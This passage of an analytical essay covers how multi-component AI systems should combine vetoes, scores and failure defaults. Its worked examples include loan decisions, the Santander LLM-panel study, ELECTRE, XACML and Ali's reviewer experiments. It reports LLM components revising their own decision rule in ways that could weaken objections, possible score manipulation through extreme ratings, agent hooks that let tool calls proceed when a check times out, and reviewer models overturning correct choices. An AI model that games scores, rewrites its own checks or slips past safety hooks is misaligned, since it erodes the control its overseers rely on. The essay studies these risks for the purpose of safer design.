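A limit on the number of rounds does not help if a component never responds. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a workflow in which two models discuss whether a patient has sepsis until they agree or reach a round limit. The workflow's structure rules out deadlock, but it does not guarantee that any single call to a model will finish. According to *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), standard workflows wait for every agent to complete a round before they check for agreement, so one slow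 agent delays all the others. Each call therefore needs its own time limit, and the system needs a default for when the time runs out.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, usually lets an action continue when a check on it gives no answer. Users can attach checks called hooks, which run in parallel before the agent uses a tool. If one hook returns "deny" and the rest return "allow", the denial wins, so each hook has a veto. But Anthropic's documentation warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a tool call. If a typical hook times out, crashes or has a misspelled file path, the call continues through the normal permission process, which may still stop it. For hooks that run a command or contact a web service, users can make such failures block the call by setting the onFailure option to "block".

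Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, has the opposite default. It can send each request to outside services, called admission webhooks, which check or alter the request before the system carries it out. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that the system rejects a request if a webhook fails or times out, so it may refuse compliant requests while a webhook is down. If two webhooks check each other's software and both stop at once, neither can restart, because each needs the other's approval. For webhooks that alter requests, the guide recommends letting the request continue after a failure and then checking the final result separately.

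Suppose each of the lender's six components answers in time for 99% of applications, and their failures are independent. Rejecting by default then refuses 5.9% of the loans that would otherwise pass, in addition to the panel's accumulated false vetoes. Accepting by default lets 1% of loans through without a sanctions check. If one applicant in 1,000 is on a sanctions list, about one loan in 100,000 would go to a sanctioned borrower because of a timeout.

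That estimate may be too low, because components may fail more often on dangerous applications. A complicated application takes longer to check, and an applicant who knows that a timeout counts as acceptance could submit documents designed to cause one. The lender can also set a different default for each component. It might block a loan when the sanctions result is missing but not when the profit estimate is missing.

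Whatever the default, the record should distinguish a missing answer from an objection. In Zabolotnii's scheme, each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown. An unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does, but the log shows that the check never finished. A check that does not apply counts as passed only if the policy records its scope and the reason for leaving it out. Whether a check failed or never finished affects what the system should do next. Repeating a sanctions search that timed out is sensible, but repeating one that found a match until it finds none would defeat its purpose. Zabolotnii also limits the number of retries.

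### Where rejection does harm

Rejecting by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and in medicine it often isn't. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and on variants of those cases. Experts rated the benefit and harm of each action a doctor might take. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models' recommendations, depending on the model. A panel that blocked every recommendation would therefore have been more dangerous than the worst of these models, unless a doctor stepped in.

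Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. If components could only strike out recommendations, even perfect vetoes would have prevented fewer than a fifth of those errors, because a veto cannot add a missing test or treatment. Components would be more useful if they could also object to omissions. But if such an objection blocks the whole plan and nobody revises it, the patient receives none of the care it recommended.

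The wording of the proposal determines what happens when components disagree. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) tells a fictional story about five devices that monitor a bullied 14-year-old at home and at school. Data from the boy's phone suggest with 90% confidence that he is fine, while data from his bed suggest with 90% confidence that something is wrong. Privacy rules prevent the devices from sharing the underlying evidence. Two devices favour acting, two oppose it and one abstains. Although no device proposes leaving the boy alone, he goes days without help because the system needs agreement to alert his parents but not to stay silent.

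In a version of the story that ends well, the devices vote four to one to alert the parents. Under unanimous veto, the one dissenting device would have blocked that alert. A rule that required unanimity to stay silent, like one that requires two models to agree before excluding a medical study, would have helped the boy in both versions. But it would also have sent an alert in a third version, where the boy is only absorbed in a new game and the alert destroys his trust.

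### Six components and six designs

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the AI laboratory at the bank Grupo Santander, tested ways out of deadlock in a February 2026 study. Six language-model components judged six proposed designs for a Byzantine consensus protocol, a method that lets computers agree even when some of them behave arbitrarily or send false messages. Three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged novelty, formal correctness and simplicity. The other three ran on GPT-4 and judged fault tolerance, proof methods and efficiency.

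Every design had already met four hard limits. It had to work whenever fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, and the number of messages could grow no faster than the square of the number of computers. It also had to include complete proofs of safety and progress and be explained in no more than 500 words. Each component then answered a questionnaire about each design with "yes" (1), "partial" (0.5) or "no" (0), and its score for that design was a weighted average of those answers.

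The researchers applied each rule once to the same six designs:

| Rule | Designs accepted | Which designs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous veto | 0 | None |
| Weighted scoring, equal weights, threshold 0.6 | 6 | All |
| Intermediate rule | 2 | VAL, PRF |
| Intermediate rule, revised | 3 | VAL, PRF, ROB |

Under unanimous veto, at least one component vetoed each design. Components concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs because their formal arguments seemed incomplete or poorly structured. The efficiency component objected to the designs with clear proofs because they required too much computation or communication. Designs with new mechanisms drew objections that they would be hard to build and operate. Under weighted scoring, every design averaged at least 0.6, so none of these objections had any effect.

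Each design's label matches the name of a component. VAL, PRF and ROB match the components for correctness, proof methods and fault tolerance, and the three designs that the intermediate rule never accepted match those for novelty, simplicity and efficiency. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say the labels are left over from when the designs were generated and that the evaluation did not depend on them. They do not say whether each design came from the model that later judged in the matching role. If so, each component judged its own design as well as the five others.

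### The intermediate rule

After unanimous veto rejected every design, the researchers asked the components to design a better rule together. The new rule had to accept more designs, keep the hard limits, handle disagreement in a principled way and finish in a limited time. It was also not allowed to reduce to a single score with a threshold. The components produced a rule with five parts.

The paper does not report the rule's numerical settings or the designs' scores, so an invented example is needed to show how it works. Suppose that a lender has four loan applications and three components:

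| Loan | Default risk | Profit | Affordability | Mean | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.2 |

Weighted scoring with a threshold of 0.6 would accept all four. The intermediate rule starts by removing every dominated proposal. One proposal dominates another if every component scores it at least as high and at least one component scores it higher. Loan A dominates loan B because it scores higher on default risk and the same on everything else, so the rule rejects B.

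The next part limits each component's regret, which is the gap between its score for a proposal and its highest score for any proposal. If s_m(p) is component m's score for proposal p, its regret is

R_m(p) = max_q s_m(q) − s_m(p)

where q runs over all the proposals. The rule rejects a proposal if any component's regret exceeds a cap, ρ. Loan C has a regret of 0.6 on default risk, because it scores 0.3 there and loan A scores 0.9. With a cap of 0.5, the rule rejects C, even though C has the same mean as A.

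Each remaining proposal then needs at least κ_t supporters in round t, where a component supports a proposal if it gives it a score of at least θ_t. These requirements fall from round to round. Suppose the first round requires all three components to score a loan at 0.75 or more, and the second requires only two to do so. Loan D has two such scores, so it qualifies in the second round. If the third round requires two scores of at least 0.6, loan A qualifies then.

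The components' scores stay fixed during these rounds. If neither θ_t nor κ_t ever rises, any proposal that has enough support in an early round also has enough in the last one. A single test at the final, loosest level would therefore find enough support for the same proposals. The extra rounds do give the components time to discuss objections.

An objection counts only if it names a checkable defect. For example, the default-risk component might object that loan A's application includes income from a job that, according to an attached letter, ended last month. Loan A then cannot pass until that component withdraws the objection or acknowledges a documented rebuttal. If the profit component only states a preference against loans of this kind, the rule ignores the comment.

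The last part is a limit on the number of rounds, after which any proposal that has not passed is rejected. This guarantees a decision, but a component could still block every proposal by raising a checkable objection to each one and never giving way.

### Which objections can still block

Under unanimous veto, a component could block a design without giving a reason. The intermediate rule ignores accept and veto verdicts and uses only the scores and the checkable objections. A component can therefore no longer block a design alone just by vetoing it or by scoring it somewhat lower than the alternatives.

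A checkable objection remains non-compensable, and only the component that raised it can declare it answered. This protects correct objections, but it equally protects wrong ones that a component does not withdraw. The protection also depends on how firmly a component maintains its objection, so a language model that gives way whenever another model contradicts it would have no effective veto.

The regret cap gives components another way to block a proposal, without stating a defect. In the example, the default-risk component stops loan C just by giving it a low score. A component could exploit this by scoring its favourite proposal 1 and all the others 0, which would give the others the maximum regret. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not test for this kind of manipulation.

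In the actual run, the intermediate rule accepted two designs that had each been vetoed by at least one component. Those vetoes must have stopped counting, either because they named no checkable defect or because the components that cast them withdrew them. The paper states that the components resolved every recorded objection to these designs, but not how many there were or how each was resolved. A rebuttal may have corrected a mistaken objection, which would be a reason to prefer the intermediate rule, or a component may have dropped an objection to a real defect, which would be a reason to distrust it.

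### What one run can support

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz present the study as a demonstration that such a rule can be built, and they don't claim statistical significance. Their caution is justified, because six rejections out of six could easily occur even if the components' standards were compatible. If each of six components independently accepted 70% of designs, about 12% of designs would pass a unanimous vote, and a set of six designs would contain no accepted design 47% of the time. The pattern of objections is better evidence of conflict, but the researchers chose designs that would provoke disagreement, and a seventh design might have satisfied every component.

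The study also has no independent measure of which designs deserved acceptance. The number of errors each rule made depends entirely on that:

| Designs that deserved acceptance | Unanimous veto | Weighted scoring | Intermediate rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 errors | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| VAL, PRF and ROB | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| VAL and PRF | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

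The hard limits do not settle whether the components that doubted the proofs were right. As formally defined, the limit on proofs requires each proof to pass an automatic checker. If the proofs did pass one, objections that they were incomplete would probably be mistaken. But de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz list verifying the limits with formal proof assistants as future work, which suggests that the actual check was weaker than the definition, so the objections may have been right.

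The result for weighted scoring depends on the threshold, and the researchers describe 0.6 as a default. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the designs passed narrowly or easily, or how many would have passed at 0.7. At some other threshold, weighted scoring might have accepted two or three designs, as the intermediate rule did, though not necessarily the same ones. The experiment therefore shows that weighted scoring can override every veto, but not that it must accept every design.

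The increase from zero to two accepted designs is also not an independent test of the intermediate rule. The components created the rule after seeing that unanimity had accepted nothing and after the researchers had asked for a rule that accepted more, and it was then tried on the same six designs. A fairer test would fix the rule first and apply it to new designs whose quality experts had already established.

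The rule also mixes two tasks, choosing the best proposals and approving all the acceptable ones. Removing dominated proposals makes sense when an engineer needs only one protocol. It makes much less sense for a lender that could grant both loan A and loan B. Loan B is acceptable, and it would have stayed under consideration if the applicant for loan A had not applied. Some of the four designs that the intermediate rule first rejected may also have been acceptable but slightly worse than another.

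The regret cap has a similar effect. With a cap of 0.3, loan A fails because its profit score of 0.6 is 0.4 below loan C's. Without loan C, the highest profit score would be 0.8, and loan A's largest regret would be only 0.2. Loan C therefore causes loan A's rejection, even though the rule also rejects loan C. Unanimous veto and weighted scoring avoid this because they judge each proposal separately. The paper defines a coordination rule as one that uses only the assessments of the proposal in question, so the intermediate rule does not qualify. Its count of accepted designs is therefore not strictly comparable with the counts for the two simpler rules.

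### Changing the rule by vote

The revised version kept all five parts and changed only settings such as the regret cap and the support requirements. At least four of the six components had to approve a change. It also needed a check that it preserved certain fixed conditions and a written record, and the previous version had to remain available in case the new one failed. Five components approved the revision, and the rule then accepted ROB as well, an increase of one design that the researchers report as 50%.

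Dominance has no adjustable setting, so the original rule cannot have rejected ROB for being dominated. ROB must have exceeded the regret cap, lacked support, or run out of rounds with an objection unresolved. If the revision raised the cap, ROB passed even though one component had scored it far below that component's favourite. The paper does not identify the component that withheld approval, so it is unclear whether that was the component the lower cap had protected.

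A component's power to object was therefore less secure than it appeared. No majority could override a checkable objection to a design, but four components could vote to change the rule that made such objections binding. The fixed conditions required that the rule respect the hard limits, keep records, finish in a limited time, remain reversible and not reduce to a single score. They did not protect a component's right to block a design by naming a checkable defect, so a later revision could have weakened that right and still met every condition.

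Repeated revisions would probably push in that direction, because the researchers measure each new version by how many designs it accepts. Loosening a requirement can raise that number even if every additional design is unsound. The researchers made only one revision and do not predict what further ones would do. A designer who never wants other merits to outweigh an objection could keep the rule protecting that objection outside the components' control, or require the consent of any component whose power a change would reduce. Requiring consent would let each component veto changes that reduce its power, so the panel could fail to agree on reforms meant to prevent deadlock.

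## Giving some objections a veto and weighing the rest

A system can treat its components differently. The lender can give a veto to the components whose objections nothing should outweigh, and add up the scores of the others. It can also make a veto depend on how serious an objection is, how many components share it, or what evidence supports it.

### Hard limits followed by scoring

The simplest combination removes every proposal that breaks a hard limit and then scores the rest. If V is the set of components with a veto, the rule accepts a proposal only if

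r_j = accept for every j in V, and Σ w_i s_i ≥ τ

where the sum runs over the components outside V, whose weights sum to one. Besanson considers weighted sums useful for this second step. The masks that some developers use in training rewards follow the same pattern.

Suppose the lender gives vetoes to sanctions and fair lending, and scores default risk and profit with equal weights and a threshold of 0.6. Fraud and affordability are harder to place, so leave them out for now. If a component objects whenever its score is below 0.5, the three rules treat three loans as follows:

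| Loan | Sanctions | Fair lending | Default risk | Profit | Weighted scoring of all four | Unanimous veto | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Grant (0.78) | Refuse | Grant (0.65) |
| F | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Grant (0.70) | Refuse | Refuse |
| G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Grant (0.73) | Grant | Refuse (0.55) |

The combined rule grants loan E because a reliable borrower makes up for a thin profit, and refuses loan F because nothing makes up for a sanctions match. It also refuses loan G, which both of the simpler rules grant although neither the borrower's reliability nor the profit is much of a reason to lend. Under weighted scoring, loan G's high sanctions and fair-lending scores raise the mean. The combined rule leaves those scores out of the total because being absent from a sanctions list is not a reason to give someone a loan. A lender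 that added the two vetoes but kept all four scores in the total would still grant loan G.

Giving fewer components a veto also reduces the number of sound loans refused. If each component wrongly objects to 5% of sound loans, independently of the others, the system refuses 9.8% of them when two components have a veto and 26.5% when six do.

However, scoring after a veto can magnify the veto's mistakes. Suppose a lender has money for one more loan and 100 candidates, 20 of which break a hard limit. If breaking the limit makes a loan more profitable, those 20 may outscore the other 80. A component that catches 90% of violations, with independent errors, will miss at least one of the 20 in 88% of such batches, and the lender will then choose one of the loans the component missed. If the lender judged each loan separately, the same component would let through only 10% of the violations. A second,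 different check on the winning loan would help, because the winner is the candidate most likely to be a violation that the first check missed.

### Too many hard limits

Anyone responsible for a single concern has a reason to ask for a hard limit on it, because the limit protects that concern completely while false vetoes mostly harm other people. If each limit wrongly blocks 5% of sound loans, and the errors are independent, twelve limits block 46% of them and twenty block 64%. With a limit for every component, the scores no longer affect the decision and the lender is back to unanimous veto, including the risk that no proposal can satisfy all the limits at once.

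A hard limit also discards information about degree. If the lender turns default risk into a limit at 0.5, it refuses a loan that scores 0.49 and considers one that scores 0.51, even though the component probably cannot measure a difference that small. It also treats scores of 0.49 and 0.01 alike. The degree of default risk matters because a higher profit can make up for a slightly riskier borrower.

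Keeping the official list of limits short is not enough to prevent deadlock if components can also veto on other grounds. In the Santander study, the deadlock came from vetoes that the components held in addition to the four hard limits.

### ELECTRE

In the mid-1960s, the decision analyst Bernard Roy and a team at the French consultancy SEMA developed a more graded solution, called ELECTRE, after running into problems with weighted sums while helping firms choose new activities. ELECTRE is now a family of methods for choosing, ranking and sorting options. Each criterion has a weight, which determines how much its support counts, and a separate veto threshold, which determines how bad an option can be on that criterion before it fails, however much support it has from the others.

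To accept or reject proposals, a designer can compare each one with a reference profile that describes a barely acceptable proposal. Let s_j be the proposal's score on criterion j and b_j the reference score. The concordance, c, is the total weight of the criteria that support the proposal:

c = Σ w_j, over every j with s_j ≥ b_j

In the basic version, the rule accepts the proposal if c ≥ λ, where λ is the required level of support, and if no criterion falls short by its veto threshold v_j or more:

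b_j − s_j < v_j for every j that has a veto threshold

Suppose the lender uses all six components with equal weights, a reference score of 0.6 on each and a λ of 0.7. The sanctions component has a veto threshold of 0.3, and the profit component has none.

| Scores | Mean | Concordance | ELECTRE | Weighted scoring, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions 0.1, the rest 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 | Refuse (veto) | Grant |
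| Profit 0.1, the rest 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 | Grant | Grant |
| Profit 0.4, the rest 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.83 | Grant | Refuse |
| Three at 1.0, three at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Refuse | Grant |

The top two loans have the same mean and the same concordance, but only the sanctions shortfall of 0.5 triggers a veto. The other two show that ELECTRE, unlike a mean, measures support by counting which criteria reach the reference score and ignores how far they exceed it, so three perfect scores cannot make up for three slightly weak ones. This is useful when the scores are only roughly comparable, as language models' scores often are, but it is a drawback when the size of a surplus matters, as it does for profit.

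Later versions let a veto take effect gradually. They add a smaller threshold p_j, below which a shortfall does not count against the proposal as a potential veto. The discordance of criterion j is

d_j = (b_j − s_j − p_j) / (v_j − p_j)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The method then reduces the concordance wherever an objection is stronger than the overall support:

σ = c × Π (1 − d_j) / (1 − c), over every j with d_j > c

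The rule accepts the proposal if its credibility, σ, is at least λ. If every criterion supports the proposal, c is 1 and is not reduced. Full versions of the rule also count a score just below the reference as partial support, but the example leaves this out.

Affordability suits this treatment. With p = 0.1, v = 0.5 and every other component at 0.9, the results are:

| Affordability score | Discordance | Credibility | Decision |
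|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Grant |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.63 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

When only a component's severe objections count as vetoes, approval from other components can outweigh its moderate objections but not its severe ones. A plain weighted sum can achieve this only by increasing the component's weight, which also gives its approval more influence.

The designer still has to choose ELECTRE's weights and veto thresholds. The method can also fail to pick a winner when it compares proposals with each other instead of with a fixed reference. For example, three loans might score (0.9, 0.7, 0.5), (0.7, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.9, 0.7) on three equally weighted criteria. The first is at least as good as the second on two of the three criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. With a λ of 0.6, these comparisons form a cycle, so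 no loan wins. Comparing each loan with a fixed reference avoids the cycle and keeps an applicant's result from depending on who else applied.

### Deny overrides and missing answers

Software that controls access to files and services often has to combine rules from several departments. XACML, a standard language for such rules, has a method called deny-overrides, in which one rule that returns "deny" overrides any number that return "permit". OASIS, the standards body behind XACML, has drafted a successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which allows two other results. "Not applicable" means the rule does not cover the request, and "indeterminate" means an error prevented an answer.

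The effect of an error depends on what the failed rule could have returned. Suppose the lender's sanctions rule can only deny. If it fails while the other rules permit, the overall result is indeterminate, because the missing answer might have been a denial. If the failed rule could only have permitted and another rule permits, the result is still permit, because the missing answer could not have changed it. Deny-overrides therefore blocks fewer requests than a method that treats every error as an objection, without ignoring a possible veto.

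OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, an earlier draft from 2024, also contains two methods that always return a definite answer. If all the lender's other rules permit a loan, the methods compare as follows:

| Sanctions rule returns | Deny-overrides | Permit-unless-deny | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
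| Not applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit gives no rule a veto, because a single permit is enough to allow the request. Permit-unless-deny gives every rule a veto, but a rule that malfunctions loses its veto. The names are easy to misread because deny-unless-permit sounds strict.

Something must still turn "indeterminate" into an action. The 2026 draft does not define what the basic type of enforcing program does in this case, although a later passage on security requires the program to deny access unless there is an explicit permit. The lender can remove the doubt by placing its deny-overrides policy inside an outer deny-unless-permit policy. The outer policy receives one result from the inner policy and turns anything other than permit into deny. This does not help if the sanctions rule returns "not applicable", because the inner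 policy will already have discarded that result. The lender has to write the sanctions rule so that it returns deny when it is unclear whether the rule applies.

OASIS gives an example close to lending, in which a policy permits access unless the person is a credit risk. This policy can admit the wrong person if the credit-risk information is missing. The server that holds it may be down, or the person may have used privacy controls to withhold it.

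A participant in an OASIS discussion objected that treating every error as a denial makes it unclear whether a denial was real or only possible. Older versions of XACML treated errors this way when combining whole policies but not when combining single rules. *XACML 3.0 wd 7*, a separate OASIS mailing-list exchange, traces this difference back to version 1.0.

A deny-overrides program can also stop at the first denial so that it doesn't have to run the remaining checks, but its record may then be incomplete. If the sanctions rule denies a loan before the fair-lending rule runs, and staff later find that the sanctions match was a mistake, they still don't know whether the loan was fair.

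### Rules that need several objections

A milder rule blocks a proposal only if at least k components object. Unanimous veto is the case where k is 1. With five redundant components, setting k to 2 requires at least four approvals, which avoids most of the false rejections that unanimous veto causes but lets a few more bad proposals through.

The same change nearly removes the veto when the components are specialised. Suppose again that the sanctions component catches 90% of matches and that each of the other five wrongly objects to 5% of loans. If the lender needs two objections to refuse a loan, a correct sanctions objection takes effect only when another component objects by mistake. The lender then grants 79.4% of loans to people on the sanctions list, compared with 7.7% when one objection is enough.

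The lender can avoid this by requiring more than one objection only where several components check the same thing. Suppose it runs three independent fraud models, each of which objects to 5% of genuine applications and 70% of forged ones. If two of the three must object, the group blocks 0.7% of genuine applications and 78.4% of forged ones, which is better than a single model on both counts. The group then has one veto, and the sanctions component has another. If any one fraud model could block, the group would stop 97.3% of forgeries but also 14.3% of genuine applications. Errors that the models share would reduce the group's gains over a single model.

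A panel can also apply different rules to different kinds of objection. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, used three language models to check answers to questions about contracts. Their system splits each answer into separate statements, and each model labels every statement as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. Under one of the panel rules, a single label of "incorrect" decides the matter, and a majority settles everything else. The results were:

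| Panel | Agreement with lawyers | Statements labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 1 |
| One "incorrect" label decides | 85.2% | 3 |
| Same rule, two judges trained on added errors | 84.5% | 20 |

Enguehard and colleagues describe the rule in the middle row as the best performer, although the majority vote was marginally more accurate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the lawyers labelled only 24 of 2,144 points as incorrect. A panel could miss all 24 and lose about one percentage point of accuracy.

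Changing the rule alone had little effect because the judges hardly ever used the label that would have decided the matter. Training two of them on answers with deliberately added errors had a much larger effect. The panel's count of 20 is close to the lawyers' 24, but the panel may not have found the same errors. Still, the results suggest that a designer should check how often a component objects before giving it a veto, since the veto will have little effect if the component almost never objects.

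### Vetoes that need evidence

A designer can also limit vetoes by requiring a reason for each one. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source software projects, has long required this of its human contributors. One qualified contributor can veto a change to a project's code, and a majority cannot overrule a valid veto. But the contributor must give a technical justification, such as a security hole or a loss of performance, and a veto without one has no force. If someone challenges a veto, another qualified voter can confirm that it is valid without agreeing with it. Apache does not allow vetoes on releases, which need at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against.

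Under the five-step rule from the Santander study, an objection similarly counted only if it named a checkable defect. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a stricter condition, in which a program checks the evidence before an objection takes effect.

In each of Ali's tasks, an agent is given seven options and should choose the best one that meets a fixed requirement. A language-model reviewer sees the task and the choice, then returns the relevant figures, a judgment on whether the choice breaks the requirement, and a recommended option. Under free review, the recommendation replaces the choice. Under the evidence rule, it replaces the choice only if a program confirms that the choice breaks the requirement and the recommendation meets it. Ali applied both rules to the same responses, so any difference in outcomes comes from the rule.

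Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed 96 policy tasks and 96 portfolio tasks. In the policy tasks, the options were positions on which seven simulated people had different preferences, and the requirement protected one person from a result too far from that person's own. In the portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects, which had to stay within a budget and serve enough members of a protected group. For every task, Ali planted one choice that was already the best, one that broke the requirement and one that complied but could be better. The table shows how the evidence rule changed the rate of ending with the best option, in percentage points, compared with free review:

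| Tasks | Model | Already the best | Breaks the requirement | Complies but could be better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With each model, free review spoiled 85 of the 96 policy choices that were already the best, and the evidence rule spoiled none. As Ali points out, the direction of this result follows from the design. A reviewer that can overturn only proven violations cannot spoil a correct choice or improve a compliant one. The experiment measures how much those two restrictions matter. The second mattered a great deal in the portfolio tasks, because the reviewers were good at finding better portfolios and the evidence rule did not let them use that ability.

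Which rule wins therefore depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let G be the evidence rule's gain on choices that were already the best, and L its loss on choices that complied but could be better. Among compliant choices, the evidence rule does better if the share that are already the best exceeds

L / (G + L)

This share is 2.3% with Qwen and 6.6% with Mistral for the policy tasks, compared with 46.2% and 68.3% for the portfolio tasks. A lender would usually prefer the evidence rule if its first agent already makes good decisions most of the time, but might not if that agent is weak and the reviewer is strong.

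When the models made their own choices in the policy tasks, neither form of review helped much. With Qwen, free review corrected two of 96 choices and spoiled seven, while the evidence rule corrected one and spoiled none. With Mistral, free review corrected six and spoiled four, and the evidence rule changed nothing. Only 14 of Qwen's choices and three of Mistral's broke the requirement, so the evidence rule had few choices to act on.

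The figure of 85 out of 96 may exaggerate how often a reviewer would interfere in practice. The reviewers could recommend keeping the original choice, but the form always asked them for a recommendation. In a follow-up with 48 policy tasks, Ali gave them explicit options to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen retained all 48 correct choices, but also retained 19 of the 48 violations and every choice it could have improved. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case. Telling a reviewer that it may leave a choice unchanged is therefore not a reliable alternative to limiting its power.

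These results apply only partly to a veto, because Ali's reviewer replaces a decision, while the lender's components can only block one. The losses of 51.0 and 87.5 points are improvements that free review made and the evidence rule prevented. A component that can only block would not have made them under either rule, though it might have prompted another attempt. The protection of correct choices applies more directly, because a false veto and a bad replacement both remove a good decision, and requiring checkable evidence can prevent both.

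### Which components should have a veto

Whether other merits could ever make up for the problem is the obvious thing to ask about a component. But this is not enough on its own, because a concern can be absolute while the component that checks it is unreliable. The designer should also ask whether any other component would notice the problem, and whether someone can check an objection once a component has raised it. Legal requirements aside, the lender might answer as follows:

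| Component | Can other merits make up for the problem? | Would other components notice? | Can staff check an objection? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | No | No | Yes, against the list entry | Veto |
| Fair lending | No | No | Sometimes | Veto on a lower standard of proof |
| Fraud | No | Sometimes | Often | Veto if proven, otherwise a low score |
| Affordability | Up to a point | Partly | Yes, from income and payments | Score with a veto threshold |
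| Default risk | Yes | Partly | Only over many loans | Score |
| Profit | Yes | No | Yes | Score |

Designers can then check these answers against error rates and costs, comparing false acceptances with false rejections as they would for unanimity. The comparison should leave out problem loans that weighted scoring would have rejected anyway. Giving a component a veto adds little if its low score is usually enough to reject a loan, even when the concern is serious.

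The main objection to requiring evidence is that some real problems are hard to prove. A fraud model may correctly suspect a forged payslip because many small details look wrong, even though no single detail is conclusive. Discrimination can be even harder to prove. The fair-lending component may be able to show good evidence of it, such as the lender's system changing its answer when only the applicant's surname changes. But a bias that appears only as a pattern over thousands of loans may leave no proof in any single application. Ali considers evidence rules most suitable for duties that a short record can verify, such as budget limits, authorisation and minimum coverage, and warns that an incomplete definition of the duty will reliably protect the wrong thing.

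In the earlier example of 10,000 loans, the sanctions component caught nine of the ten matches and wrongly blocked about 500 sound loans. Suppose that requiring evidence for a veto cuts the false vetoes to 50 but also cuts the matches caught to six, because the other three lack a document that would confirm the person's identity. The requirement then saves about 450 sound loans but lets through three more sanctioned borrowers. It is worthwhile only if lending to a sanctioned person costs less than about 150 times as much as refusing a sound loan.

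Evidence requirements also give applicants a reason to withhold information that would prove an objection. An applicant who shares a name with someone on the list may keep the component from confirming a match by leaving out a date of birth. The lender can prevent this by making a complete identity record a separate hard limit, so that the applicant has to supply the evidence.

Asking a reviewer for more evidence can make it worse at reporting what it has found. Ali added one figure to the record that reviewers had to complete. After free review by Mistral, the share of violating choices that ended in a compliant option fell from 100% to 85.4%, and 38 of the model's 288 responses no longer fitted the required format. Qwen found the best option less often, though Mistral found it more often. Because a component can lose a valid objection through a clerical error, a designer should ask only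 for evidence that someone will check.

An objection without proof can still affect the decision. In the fraud example, the lender could let a proven forgery block the loan and let suspicion lower the fraud score, which counts in the weighted total. A fraud score of 0.2 based on suspicion alone would lead to rejection of a marginal application but not an excellent one. This is reasonable for a vague suspicion about a small loan, but harder to defend for an unproven sanctions match, because a strong application is no evidence that the applicant is not the sanctioned person.

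## Repair, human review and override after a veto

After a veto, a lender can refuse the loan, hold it for a person to review, change it and check it again, or grant it anyway and record the override. It should refuse the loan if the applicant is confirmed to be on the sanctions list, but hold it if only the name matches. If the only problem is that the monthly payments are too high, the lender can offer a smaller loan.

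An override can correct a mistaken veto or set aside a valid one. If staff find that the applicant only shares a name with someone on the list, the objection was wrong, and overriding it leaves the lender's rule intact. If they lend to the listed person because the loan is profitable, they have let profit outweigh an objection that no benefit was supposed to outweigh, which the law may forbid. The lender's records should show which kind of override occurred.

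### Checking a repaired proposal again

A repair can invalidate a check that the proposal has already passed. Suppose the affordability component rejects a $10,000 loan, so the lender reduces it to $9,000. If the profit component rejects loans under $10,000, its acceptance of the original loan does not apply to the smaller one.

Besanson studied this problem in a simulation of stock orders, published in August 2026. The controls again cover evidence, authority and budget. The evidence control replaces an outdated unit cost with a trusted one, and the authority control caps an order's value. In one case the new cost raised an order's value from 31.06 to 40.02, above the cap of 35.54. The order passed at the old cost but should have failed at the new one.

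Besanson's procedure has three steps:

1. The evidence control checks the order and repairs it if it can.
2. The system recalculates everything that depends on the repaired value, such as the order's total and its predicted effect on the budget.
3. Every control, including the evidence control, checks the repaired order, and the strictest response decides.

Besanson built one scenario to provoke the failure, setting each cap about halfway between the order's values before and after repair. Over 30 runs, a single round of checks and the full procedure disagreed on an average of 207.5 orders per run. In the run Besanson describes in most detail, the evidence control repaired 439 of 10,164 orders. Without fresh checks, 239 of those would have gone out above their caps. Because Besanson chose the caps, these counts show that the failure can happen but not how common it is in real businesses.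 With fresh checks, no order in any run broke a limit, which is expected because the last check covers the order that goes out.

Conversely, if the outdated cost is too high, a single round of checks can mistakenly block an order that would comply once corrected.

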